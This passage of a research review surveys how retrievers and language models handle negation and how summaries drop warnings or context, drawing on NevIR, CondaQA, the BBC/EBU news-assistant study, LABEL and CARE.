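Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 separates the originals from their edited twins much better than the embedding models do. The scores support this, but they don't measure whether a ranking is correct, because each query in this benchmark only names a topic, and a good retriever might reasonably return both versions. In NevIR, by contrast, only one of the two versions answers each query. The embedding models' result near 50 percent, together with score gaps of about 0.01, shows that the edits barely changed their scores, not that they ranked anything wrongly.

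BM25's 84 percent also probably does not reflect the meaning of the claims, because BM25 scores documents only by their words and length. An edit may have lowered a document's score by removing a word that matched the query or by making the document slightly longer, whether or not it changed the meaning. A simple control would be to make equally small edits that keep the meaning. If BM25 still scored the originals higher about 84 percent of the time, negation would not explain the result.

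The benchmark's original purpose was to find out whether retrievers favor claims that are familiar from their training over contradicting evidence in a collection. On that question, the near-even split is mildly good news, since the embedding models showed little preference for the original claims. (The researchers didn't check that the claims were in fact familiar to the models.)

They also added the edited documents to the original collections and measured the share of a topic's claims that appeared in the top 20 results. This share fell by about 0.18 for the embedding models and 0.145 for BM25. Some decline was inevitable because the same 20 results now had to cover up to twice as many claims. The embedding models started from a higher share, so all three relative declines were similar, at 21 to 24 percent.

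Some of the pairs are also not clean opposites. Two people checked a sample of 120 that deliberately included doubtful cases. One found that 88 percent of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim, while the other found only 58 percent. If an edited document still supports the original claim somewhere, its score should be similar to the unedited document's.

### Training retrievers on negation

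Training retrievers on examples with negation helps them tell a claim from its denial, but often makes them much worse at ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained a popular embedding model on NevIR's training pairs and raised its NevIR score from 11.1 to 50.1 percent. They also tested it on MS MARCO, a standard collection of real search queries. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first right answer, or 0 if none is in the top ten. After training, the model averaged 0.06, which is close to useless. It had stopped matching names properly and returned passages about other famous people.

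When training stopped at a point that balanced both tests, the model scored 48.9 percent on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. The same rule worked better for a cross-encoder, which scored 71.6 percent on NevIR and 0.30 instead of 0.16 on MS MARCO. A language model used as a reranker improved on NevIR without getting worse at ordinary ranking.

Training a model on one kind of negation also doesn't necessarily improve it on another. ExcluIR tests retrieval on queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Of the four models that van den Elsen and colleagues trained, only the cross-encoder improved on ExcluIR after training on NevIR, or on NevIR after training on ExcluIR.

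Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*. They sort negation into types, including plain words such as "not", exclusions such as "besides", prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", inherently negative verbs such as "avoid" and "refuse", and pairs of opposites such as "fast" and "slow". Of 225 NevIR pairs that they classified automatically, 79 used plain negation, 54 a prefix or suffix, and 44 a negative word. More than 81 percent of ExcluIR consisted of exclusions. This variety matters for cautionary sources because one safety page may begin every line with "do not" while another puts its whole list under "Common mistakes".

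They then generated training data that covered all the types. Mixing it with NevIR's data helped an embedding model learn faster. After one pass, the model scored 36 percent on NevIR, compared with 12 percent when trained on NevIR alone. But the final scores were about the same, and performance on MS MARCO dropped more with the mixed data. The generated data may be part of the problem, because people who tried the ranking task on it ranked only about 66 percent of the pairs correctly.

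*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that the type of negation matters in training too. Tan and Blanco further trained existing language models to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Examples with words like "unable" and "careless" helped most, and the usual examples with "not" and similar single words helped least.

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trained an embedding model on 31,000 sentences, each with several negated versions and two hedged ones (with words such as "probably"). Training moved the hedged versions closer to the original and the negated ones further away. Before training, the model rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training, the first similarity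 fell to 0.39 and the second rose to 0.85.

The model's NevIR score rose from 8.1 to 40.6 percent, but its average on a set of general retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Training on the negated sentences without the hedged ones hurt retrieval even more, so the hedged sentences seem to have preserved some of the model's general ability. The same data raised the NevIR score of the language model Llama-3-8B from 74.0 to 78.1 percent but lowered its score on school mathematics from 75.4 to 67.1.

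*NSFL* (2026) avoids the cost of retraining by changing only the scores. For a negated query $q_2$ and its positive counterpart $q_1$, it replaces the score $S(q_2,d)$ of a document $d$ with

$$S(q_2,d)+\big[S(q_2,d)-S(q_1,d)\big].$$

The part in brackets is the small change in score caused by the negation, and adding it again doubles its effect. This raised the share of fully correct NevIR pairs by 19 to 25 percentage points. But the method needs both wordings of the query, and it doesn't help someone who asks a plain question and gets a page full of warnings.

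### When the denial is the right page to find

People who search for safety advice often ask yes-or-no questions. NevIR excludes these because both documents in a pair would be relevant. Someone who asks "Can I put a wool sweater in the dryer?" needs a page with the answer no, since the heat can shrink the sweater and it should dry flat. A retriever that favored passages matching the question's wording would rank that page lower. Training that moves a sentence away from its negation could have this effect if the model treats the question like the false statement that wool can go in the dryer. For such questions, a retriever that ignores the negation and finds everything on wool and dryers works correctly.

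The effect on the answer depends on how many passages the system keeps. In the collection that Bian and colleagues searched, both the right passage and its opposite were among the top ten results for 93 percent of queries, before any reranking. A language model given all ten would usually have received both and could have detected the conflict. A featured snippet shows only one passage, so a nearly random choice between the two can determine the whole answer.

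A system can also deliberately leave the judgment about agreement to a later step. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for medical papers contradicting a given claim. Attempts to do this with embeddings failed almost completely, because papers for and against a claim had similar embeddings. In the final version, BM25 fetches 1,000 papers on the subject, a filter keeps sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of", and a language model identifies which of these contradict the claim. BM25 only has to find papers on the right topic, but the filter would miss a refutation that contains no such phrase. The system came second in a 2025 competition on finding contradictions.

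Weller and colleagues used the 2021 seizure snippet to explain why retrieval needs a test like NevIR, but a system with a perfect NevIR score might still have produced that snippet. The hospital's page was a good result, and even the best cross-encoder can't correct the error if the "do not" is missing from the text it scores, or if Google drops it only when displaying the answer. Better retrieval could have helped if the page also listed the correct steps and the system scored the list of prohibited acts together with its "do not". A good reranker might then have put the correct steps first.

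## Experiments on whether language models follow negation when they answer

Even when a search system finds the right passage and keeps its "not", the language model that writes the answer can still get the meaning wrong. Experiments on this put the negation either in the source or in the question. In the first case, a page might state that a museum doesn't open on Mondays, and someone asks whether they can visit on Monday. In the second, someone might ask which museum doesn't open on Mondays.

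Most recent experiments put the negation in the question, whereas in the 2021 seizure case it was in the source. A poor score on these experiments therefore doesn't show that a model would misread a list of warnings.

### CondaQA and negation in the source

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, tested whether models notice a negation in the passage they are reading. Crowdworkers chose Wikipedia passages that contained a negation, which could be a word like "illegal" or "avoid" as well as "not". They rewrote each passage in three ways:

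- They paraphrased the negated statement without changing its meaning.
- They changed the scope of the negation, meaning the part of the statement it applies to. One passage said that selling alcohol and transporting it outside the home both became illegal during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak. In the edited version, only selling it did.
- They undid the negation, so that the passage affirmed what it had denied.

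The workers also wrote questions about what the original passage implied and answered them for all four versions. A model that always answered "No" would be right almost half the time, so the researchers also measured consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for every version of the passage.

| | Correct answers (percent) | Correct for all four versions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
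| People | 91.9 | 81.6 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CondaQA | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| InstructGPT, given examples and told to reason step by step | 66.3 | 27.3 |
| InstructGPT, given examples only | 60.9 | 20.3 |
| Always answering "No" | 47.8 | 1.4 |

The most relevant result for search comes from 1,080 cases in which undoing the negation in a passage should have changed the answer. UnifiedQA, the best model tested, changed its answer in only 43.5 percent of them.

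Some of the errors probably had little to do with negation. The questions average 24 words, and many require background knowledge. One passage explains that unprocessed palm oil is deep red because it contains a lot of carotene, and the question is whether a shopper who wants carotene should choose oil by its color. A model could interpret "unprocessed" correctly and still give the wrong answer.

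These results are now mostly of historical interest. Tan and Blanco ran CondaQA again in 2026, but on small models. Llama 3.2 3B, without extra training, answered 58.9 percent of the questions correctly and was consistent on 14.8 percent. These scores are weak evidence of how well the far larger models behind today's search answers handle negation.

### Naming a city that isn't the capital

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues studied negation in the question. They took questions from six existing tests of factual knowledge, logical reasoning and image understanding, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?", which any city except New Delhi would answer correctly. After removing ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, they had 105,048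 pairs of original and negated questions.

The table shows how often a model that answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated question, which is always a mistake.

| Model | Developer | Repeated the original answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 71.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google | 60.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 52.6 |
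| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 37.4 |

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city. The larger Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. Four years earlier, *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) had found the opposite with two older model families, GPT-3 and OPT, whose larger versions tended to do worse on negated prompts.

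Recent commercial models fail surprisingly often at this simple task, but the questions are also strange, since hardly anyone wants to know what isn't the capital of India. A model might treat the "not" as a typo and answer the question the person probably meant. That would be a sensible guess in a search box, but the test counts it as a failure.

Negation seems to matter much less in ordinary questions. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analyzed 369,837 questions they had put to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The correlation with the risk of a wrong answer was 0.028 for questions containing a negation and 0.271 for questions that were too vague, where 0 means no relationship. Negation mattered more once the researchers accounted for other features of the questions, but still much less than vagueness.

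### How "not" changes the answer inside a model

A language model processes a prompt in layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons then adjust the result. The final result determines the score of every possible next word. Yoon and colleagues added "not" to questions and looked for the heads and neurons that changed most, working mostly with Gemma 3 12B.

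The researchers found three changes inside the model when a question about the capital of Spain is negated. Some attention heads take less information from the word "Spain", which weakens the model's recall of "Madrid". Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons also raise the scores of particular cities, such as Paris.

To test whether these parts cause the change, the researchers took questions on which the model had switched to another answer. They reset five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without the "not", and the model returned to its original answer in 56.3 percent of cases.

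The neurons tend to favor the same few candidates regardless of which answer the model should exclude. If they favor Paris, the model will be right when it should exclude the capital of Spain but wrong when it should exclude the capital of France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the replacement they favored most.

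When a model failed, the same parts of it had usually responded to the "not", but too weakly. In one attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it failed. Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by comparing the scores they gave to a right and a wrong ending. Adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction more than 95 percent of the time, but the right ending scored higher than the wrong one in only 45.2 to 57.6 percent of cases, about what guessing would achieve.

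Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not "not" is present. Switching off attention from a certain layer onward raised accuracy to between 64.2 and 68.7 percent, though these figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model. Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is too weak. The two explanations are compatible, since in both the model registers the "not" but a stronger association overrides it.

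If the same thing happens when a model reads a web page, it would be more likely to get some warnings right than others. Most pages on seizures agree that nothing should go in the person's mouth, so the model's training would support the warning. A model would be more likely to misread a page that refutes a popular belief. Bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator, for example, but many people think it keeps longer there, and a model might have learned the mistake better than the correction. This is speculation, since neither study gave models a page that denied a common belief.

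### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It starts from the scores $\ell$ that the model gives to each possible first word of the answer, for the plain question and for the negated one. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\ell_{\text{target}}=\ell_{\text{plain}}+\beta\,(\ell_{\text{negated}}-\ell_{\text{plain}}),\qquad \beta\ge 1$$

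With $\beta=1$, the target is the model's existing scores for the negated question. The method raises $\beta$ until another word outscores the original answer by a margin, which is larger if the model was more confident to begin with.

In an invented example, Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 for "What is the capital of Spain?" Adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so the model still answers Madrid, which is now wrong. If the required margin is half of Madrid's original lead of 4, Paris must score 2 points more than Madrid. Setting $\beta=2$ gives target scores of 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. Training moves the model toward these targets and penalizes any change in how it answers questions without negation.

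The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the six tests and compared ALiT with three standard methods. The table shows percentages for the other five tests. Variety is 100 minus the share of the most common answer within each category.

| Training | Changed the answer | New answer was of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
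| Unlikelihood training, which makes the original answer less probable | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Direct preference optimization, which rewards a better answer over a worse one | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

ALiT is the only method that raised the first figure without badly lowering one of the others. Fine-tuning mostly taught the model a few stock replies, and variety fell from 90.9 to 8.0 percent on the test it had trained on. The other two methods often produced answers of the wrong kind. ALiT only slightly lowered the average score on four unrelated tests of general ability, from 78.0 to 77.7 percent.

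ALiT didn't remove the problem of favorite answers, though. When the original answer was also the usual replacement, it raised the share of changed answers only from 34.2 to 40.2 percent. All of these tests negate the question, so they don't show whether ALiT would help a model follow a "do not" on a web page.

### Yes-or-no questions and prohibitions

Models do far better when a negated question has a clear answer. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested yes-or-no questions and logically related rewordings on models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the rewording negated the question, the models' answers were consistent 92.3 to 99.1 percent of the time. The lowest score came from GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, while the same model without reasoning scored 98.6 percent. These high scores support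 the idea that models fail on "What is not the capital of India?" partly because the question is so odd.

Models follow negation less reliably on questions of judgment. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone in a moral dilemma "should" do something, and separately whether the person "should not" do it. About three-quarters of the time, four small open models disagreed with both statements. Commercial models were mostly more consistent, though several still shifted a good deal. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was less than half as sensitive to the wording as the version that doesn't.

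The forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" exaggerated the problem. Human coders read 198 of the responses and found that in 13 percent of them, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict. The required format made the models give a verdict before explaining it.

*Don't Say It!* (2026) tested whether models obey prohibitions in their own instructions. Models had to describe a word without using forbidden words, as in the party game Taboo. The small Gemma 3 4B complied 98.5 percent of the time when it got the list of forbidden words in advance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied 92.3 percent of the time with reasoning and 72.2 percent without it. Obeying such an instruction is a different task from reading "don't use a tourniquet" on a page about snakebites and passing the warning on correctly.

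### Testing a whole page

Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would matter most for search. In it, leading models of late 2026 would read a long page that lists errors under a heading such as "Common mistakes", then answer a plain question about what to do.

The nearest recent evidence is about consistency in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture do not have steam rising from them. Several models got it wrong, though they may have misread the picture rather than the word "not". Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every one of several attempts and variants. A search engine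 answers the same question many times in many wordings, so an occasional misreading would still reach a lot of people.

CondaQA's design would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could take a page on washing wool and write the same advice in four ways: as errors under a "How not to" heading, as errors under "Common mistakes", as lines that each begin with "Do not", and as positive instructions. They would then ask each model how to wash a wool sweater and count a success only if it recommended cool water and gentle handling for all four versions. They could also move the heading further from the list to test whether distance affects the answers.

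## Studies of what summaries leave out

A language model can interpret every "not" on a page correctly and still mislead people by leaving sentences out. Older summarizing programs have this problem too, even though they only copy sentences from the source and so can't invent facts. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) found a fault in 30.3 percent of the copied-sentence summaries it checked.

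### How copied sentences can mislead

Zhang and colleagues took 100 news articles and had 16 programs summarize each one, which produced 1,600 summaries. Each program copied sentences or parts of sentences and kept them in their original order. Two people labeled every summary for five kinds of fault. (A summary can have more than one.)

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
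| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "she" refers to something different than in the article | Indian army climbers planned to clean up Mount Everest because people leave trash there. A summary wrongly suggests that the reason is that most climbers never reach the top. | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | It's unclear what such a word refers to | "Its website" could mean a gas company's site or its regulator's. | 15.4% |
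| Incorrect discourse | Copied pieces join up into a claim that the article didn't make | A summary falsely implies that 200 climbers died cleaning up trash. They died trying to climb Everest. | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A piece lacks the text that completes it | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash", without the sentence that the "but" responds to. | 10.7% |
| Other misleading selection | The selection as a whole gives a wrong impression | A summary wrongly suggests that football players and wrestlers won a steak-eating contest. A 124-pound mother of four won it. | 4.9% |

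Another case of incomplete discourse more closely resembles the incidents with search answers. A summary ended with the false claim that a Houston family's daughters "were the first all-female quintuplets". The article had said that early news reports called them the first born in the United States, then corrected those reports because quintuplet girls had been born in San Antonio in 1959. Zhang and colleagues point out that the summary lost the words "born in the U.S.", but it also lost "Early news reports said" and the correction, so it contradicted the article using only words copied from it.

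The summaries with the fewest faults consisted of the first three sentences of each article. They averaged 0.05 kinds of fault per summary. The worst program, which copied the parts of sentences that best matched the wording of a human-written summary, averaged 1.04. A similar program that copied whole sentences averaged 0.63, which suggests that smaller pieces lose more of their context. Copying the opening suits news articles because reporters put the main points first, but the first three sentences of a web page on laundry might not mention wool.

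The 30.3 percent includes some minor faults, such as an unclear "its". Readers can see that something is missing and are unlikely to act on a wrong guess about whose website it is.

### Support and completeness

Automatic checks of a summary usually take each of its sentences and look for support in the source. Checking whether the summary is complete requires taking each sentence of the source and asking whether the summary needed it. A summary can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, if a library lets students borrow twenty books and everyone else five, "The library lends books" is fully supported but leaves out how many books a reader can borrow.

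Summaries made of sentences copied from the source pass a support check almost automatically. The training data for one checking program, FactCC, even included copied sentences as examples of faithful summaries. Zhang and colleagues count only two of the five faults, incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse, as unsupported by the source, so even a perfect support checker would miss the more common ones.

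Zhang and colleagues compared existing checking programs with the human labels, using a scale on which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Three programs built to check faithfulness scored between 0.05 and 0.17. A fourth, which measures how similar two texts are, scored 0.37. Their own program scored 0.54. Among other things, it looks for sentences that start with words like "but" when the sentence before them is missing.

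That method can detect an omission only if it leaves a trace, and a missing warning may leave none. Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews checked claims against the cited pages, so it could also miss omitted warnings.

### Study results that become general rules

Language models that write their own sentences can also lose limits by rephrasing them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this with ten models and 4,900 summaries, mostly of abstracts from science and medical journals. They labeled a text "generalized" if it did any of the following when reporting results:

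- It described a whole category of people or things instead of those in the study.
- It used the present tense, as in "the treatment reduces pain" instead of "reduced".
- It recommended an action instead of reporting a finding.

One abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary overstated this by describing the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The original conclusion covered only those doses and that period and made no general claim about safety.

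The table shows the percentage of summaries with a generalized conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 percent had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
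| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and overall it raised the odds of one by a factor of 1.9. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired in the way that telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, but they didn't test this. Reducing the randomness of the output to its lowest setting cut the odds by 76 percent.

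"Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research" recommends Claude for science summaries because its results didn't differ significantly from the originals. The recommendation is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries generalized twice as often as the abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

For 100 full-length medical articles, the researchers also had summaries by experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts generalized about as much as the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. Length could explain some of that gap, because a longer summary has more chances to include at least one broad claim. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university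 press office might have generalized more.

These percentages count changes in wording, many of which are harmless. If a paper reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, a summary that changed this to "is associated" would count as generalized. The researchers didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. They suggest that developers have their systems always report results in the past tense. This would improve the scores, but a past-tense summary can still leave out the dose and the length of the study.

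The newest models tested date from early 2025. At the time, newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that this was partly because the models were trained on human ratings, since people may prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

### What news assistants leave out

Someone who asks a chatbot about the news may not know which article the answer came from or what it left out, whereas a reader of a science summary can at least look up the paper. In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Press Gazette reported that one Gemini answer incorrectly stated that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) recommends that smokers who want to quit use methods other than vaping. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses to news* also explained that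 the NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit.

The same answer mentioned that the NHS advises people not to start vaping. That is sensible advice for people who don't smoke, but vaping can help smokers give up a worse habit. Gemini may have dropped the condition "if you don't smoke", which would have reversed the advice for smokers, the people most likely to ask.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of the same four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 percent of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent). The journalists counted context as missing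 if a non-expert would need it to understand the answer and not be misled.

In the clearest example, ChatGPT wrongly said that researchers had analyzed 219 extreme weather events in 2024 and found that climate change had intensified 25 of them. The researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The figures 219 and 25 were both correct, but leaving out the 29 changed the share of events intensified by climate change from 86 percent to 11 percent.

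Other answers left out a probability or an opposing view. After an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey forecast a 35 percent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity mentioned the range but said only that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which makes the forecast look like an early count. Copilot cited an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but presented only one of the two sides.

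Copilot's answers had significant problems with context 23 percent of the time, compared with roughly 10 percent for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suspected the reason was that Copilot's answers were the shortest. Longer answers have room for more context, but Peters and Chin-Yee's results suggest they could also contain more overstated claims.

In the BBC's own figures, the share of answers with significant context problems fell from 22 to 13 percent between the two rounds, and Gemini's share fell from 36 to 5 percent. But the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and the method changed slightly. The second round took place in May and June 2025, and companies have since replaced the assistants it tested.

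The ratings depended heavily on the rater. Journalists at one broadcaster found significant context problems in 4 percent of answers, while those at another found them in 24 percent. Some of that gap could reflect differences between languages, but journalists can also disagree about what a non-expert needs to know. Checking a single answer could take them several hours, so someone with a quick question is unlikely to do the same.

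### Drug warnings missing from the sources

Sometimes a summary leaves out a warning because its sources did. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) examined how often ordinary texts about a drug mention its contraindications, the conditions that make the drug dangerous to take. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin is unsafe for people with the muscle-weakening disease myasthenia gravis because it can make the weakness worse.

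The researchers took 574 drugs from a medical database and randomly chose three approved uses and three contraindications for each. They then searched for the names of those diseases in each drug's Wikipedia article and in up to 40 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Half of the abstracts came from a search about treatment and half from a search about harms. For 472 of the drugs, they also searched the labels that US regulators require. The last column compares uses with contraindications of the same drug, so a famous drug's longer article doesn't distort the comparison.

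| Text | Approved uses named | Contraindications named | Odds of naming a use, relative to a contraindication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Official US labels | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The percentages are low overall partly because the database often lists a very specific form of a disease where a text gives only its general name. This mismatch affects the labels too, yet they named uses and contraindications about equally often.

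Only 2.6 percent of the contraindications in the sample appeared in the labels' "Contraindications" sections. Most of the others that the labels named were in sections on warnings and on particular groups of patients. A search system that fetched only the "Contraindications" section would miss nearly all the contraindications.

Rayeed and colleagues then tested five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions, without giving the models any text to consult. Random guessing would score 20 percent. The score for approved uses rose from 31.5 percent with the smallest model to 49.8 percent with the largest, but the score for contraindications stayed between 22.2 and 27.2 percent at every size.

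The researchers attribute this to what the models had read, which seems plausible but is probably only part of the explanation. Even when Wikipedia named the disease, the largest model was right about 84.2 percent of the uses and only 40.0 percent of the contraindications. The researchers suggest that articles state uses near the top and bury warnings in long lists. The largest model tested had just 14 billion parameters, so these scores may be a poor guide to the models behind today's search answers.

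The models had no special difficulty with warnings when given the relevant text. When the researchers supplied a passage from Wikipedia or PubMed that named the disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points for contraindications and 11.1 points for uses. Switching to a passage from the official label raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0 to 55.8 percent when the label named the condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points when the label didn't.

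Search engines could therefore address this fairly easily by fetching the official label when a question is about a drug's safety. But someone who asks "What does ciprofloxacin treat?" may also need the warning, even though the question isn't about safety.

### How CARE finds omissions

A program that looks for omissions has to read the source as well as the summary. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step program for medical summaries that shows a clinician the source sentences the summary probably should have included.

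GPT-5, a strong language model, gives each sentence in a set of example documents two labels. One marks whether a good summary should include the sentence, using a human-written summary as a guide, and the other marks whether the machine-written summary includes it. An important sentence that the machine-written summary leaves out counts as a true omission.

Second, a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates every source sentence five times for importance and for absence from the summary. Importance is 1 for "essential", 0.5 for "relevant" and 0 for "not relevant". Absence is 1 for "omitted", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 for "covered". The program averages the five ratings.

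Third, it shows the clinician a sentence only if both averages reach their thresholds. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, and the summary of a note about a knee injury tells the patient to wear a brace. That instruction is incomplete, because she should take the brace off at night.

| Sentence in the note | Importance | Absence from the summary | Shown to the clinician? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pain began after a fall. | 0.8 | 0.0 | No, the summary has it |
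| Penicillin gives her a rash. | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| She should wear the brace by day and take it off at night. | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| She came to the clinic by bus. | 0.0 | 1.0 | No, it doesn't matter |

If the threshold for absence were 0.6, the program would still show the penicillin sentence, but not the one about the brace. It would then miss one of two true omissions, a loss of 50 percent for this document. In general,

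$$\text{loss}=\frac{\text{true omissions not shown}}{\text{all true omissions}},$$

and a document without true omissions has a loss of 0.

Fourth, the program uses the example documents to set the thresholds. It tries pairs in a fixed order, starting with 0 and 0, which shows the clinician everything. For each pair, it computes the average loss and an upper limit on the probability of a result that low if the true average loss were above 15 percent. A pair passes if this limit is at most 0.05. The program stops at the first pair that fails and uses the passing pair that shows the fewest sentences.

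With 100 example documents and invented losses, the test might go as follows. (The real program has 441 pairs to try.)

| Thresholds for importance and absence | Average loss | Sentences shown per document | Result of the test | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0% | 50 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 3% | 22 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 7% | 14 | 0.033 | Yes |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 8% | 12 | 0.075 | No |

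The program would choose 0.5 and 0.5. A loss of 8 percent is well under 15 percent but fails, because 100 documents are too few to rule out luck. With fewer than 19 documents, no pair can pass even with no loss, since $0.85^{18}$ is above 0.05.

The program is guaranteed, with 95 percent confidence, to miss at most 15 percent of the true omissions in an average document. This guarantee applies only to documents like the examples, so a hospital has to set the thresholds using its own records. It doesn't cover any particular patient. In the three collections with long documents, the program missed at least one true omission in 56 to 94 percent of documents.

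The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 labels each sentence as covered or not, and it accepts paraphrases. If it labeled the whole sentence about the brace as covered because the summary included "wear a knee brace", the missing "take it off at night" wouldn't count as a true omission, and the guarantee wouldn't apply to it.

### How much a clinician must still read

Bedi and colleagues tested the program on five collections of documents, using summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B. The program found about 90 percent of the true omissions in each collection, but often by showing the clinician most of the source.

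| Source documents | Sentences per document | Sentences shown | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 2.1 | 26% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 52.0 | 15.2 | 29% |
| Records of hospital stays | 115.3 | 71.4 | 62% |
| Notes used for discharge summaries | 358.5 | 235.8 | 66% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 122.4 | 72% |

CARE also flags summary sentences that lack support in the source, using a separate threshold. For hospital stays, the clinician has to check only 2.3 flagged summary sentences per document, compared with 71.4 source sentences for omissions. That difference helps explain why most automatic checks test for unsupported statements but not for omissions.

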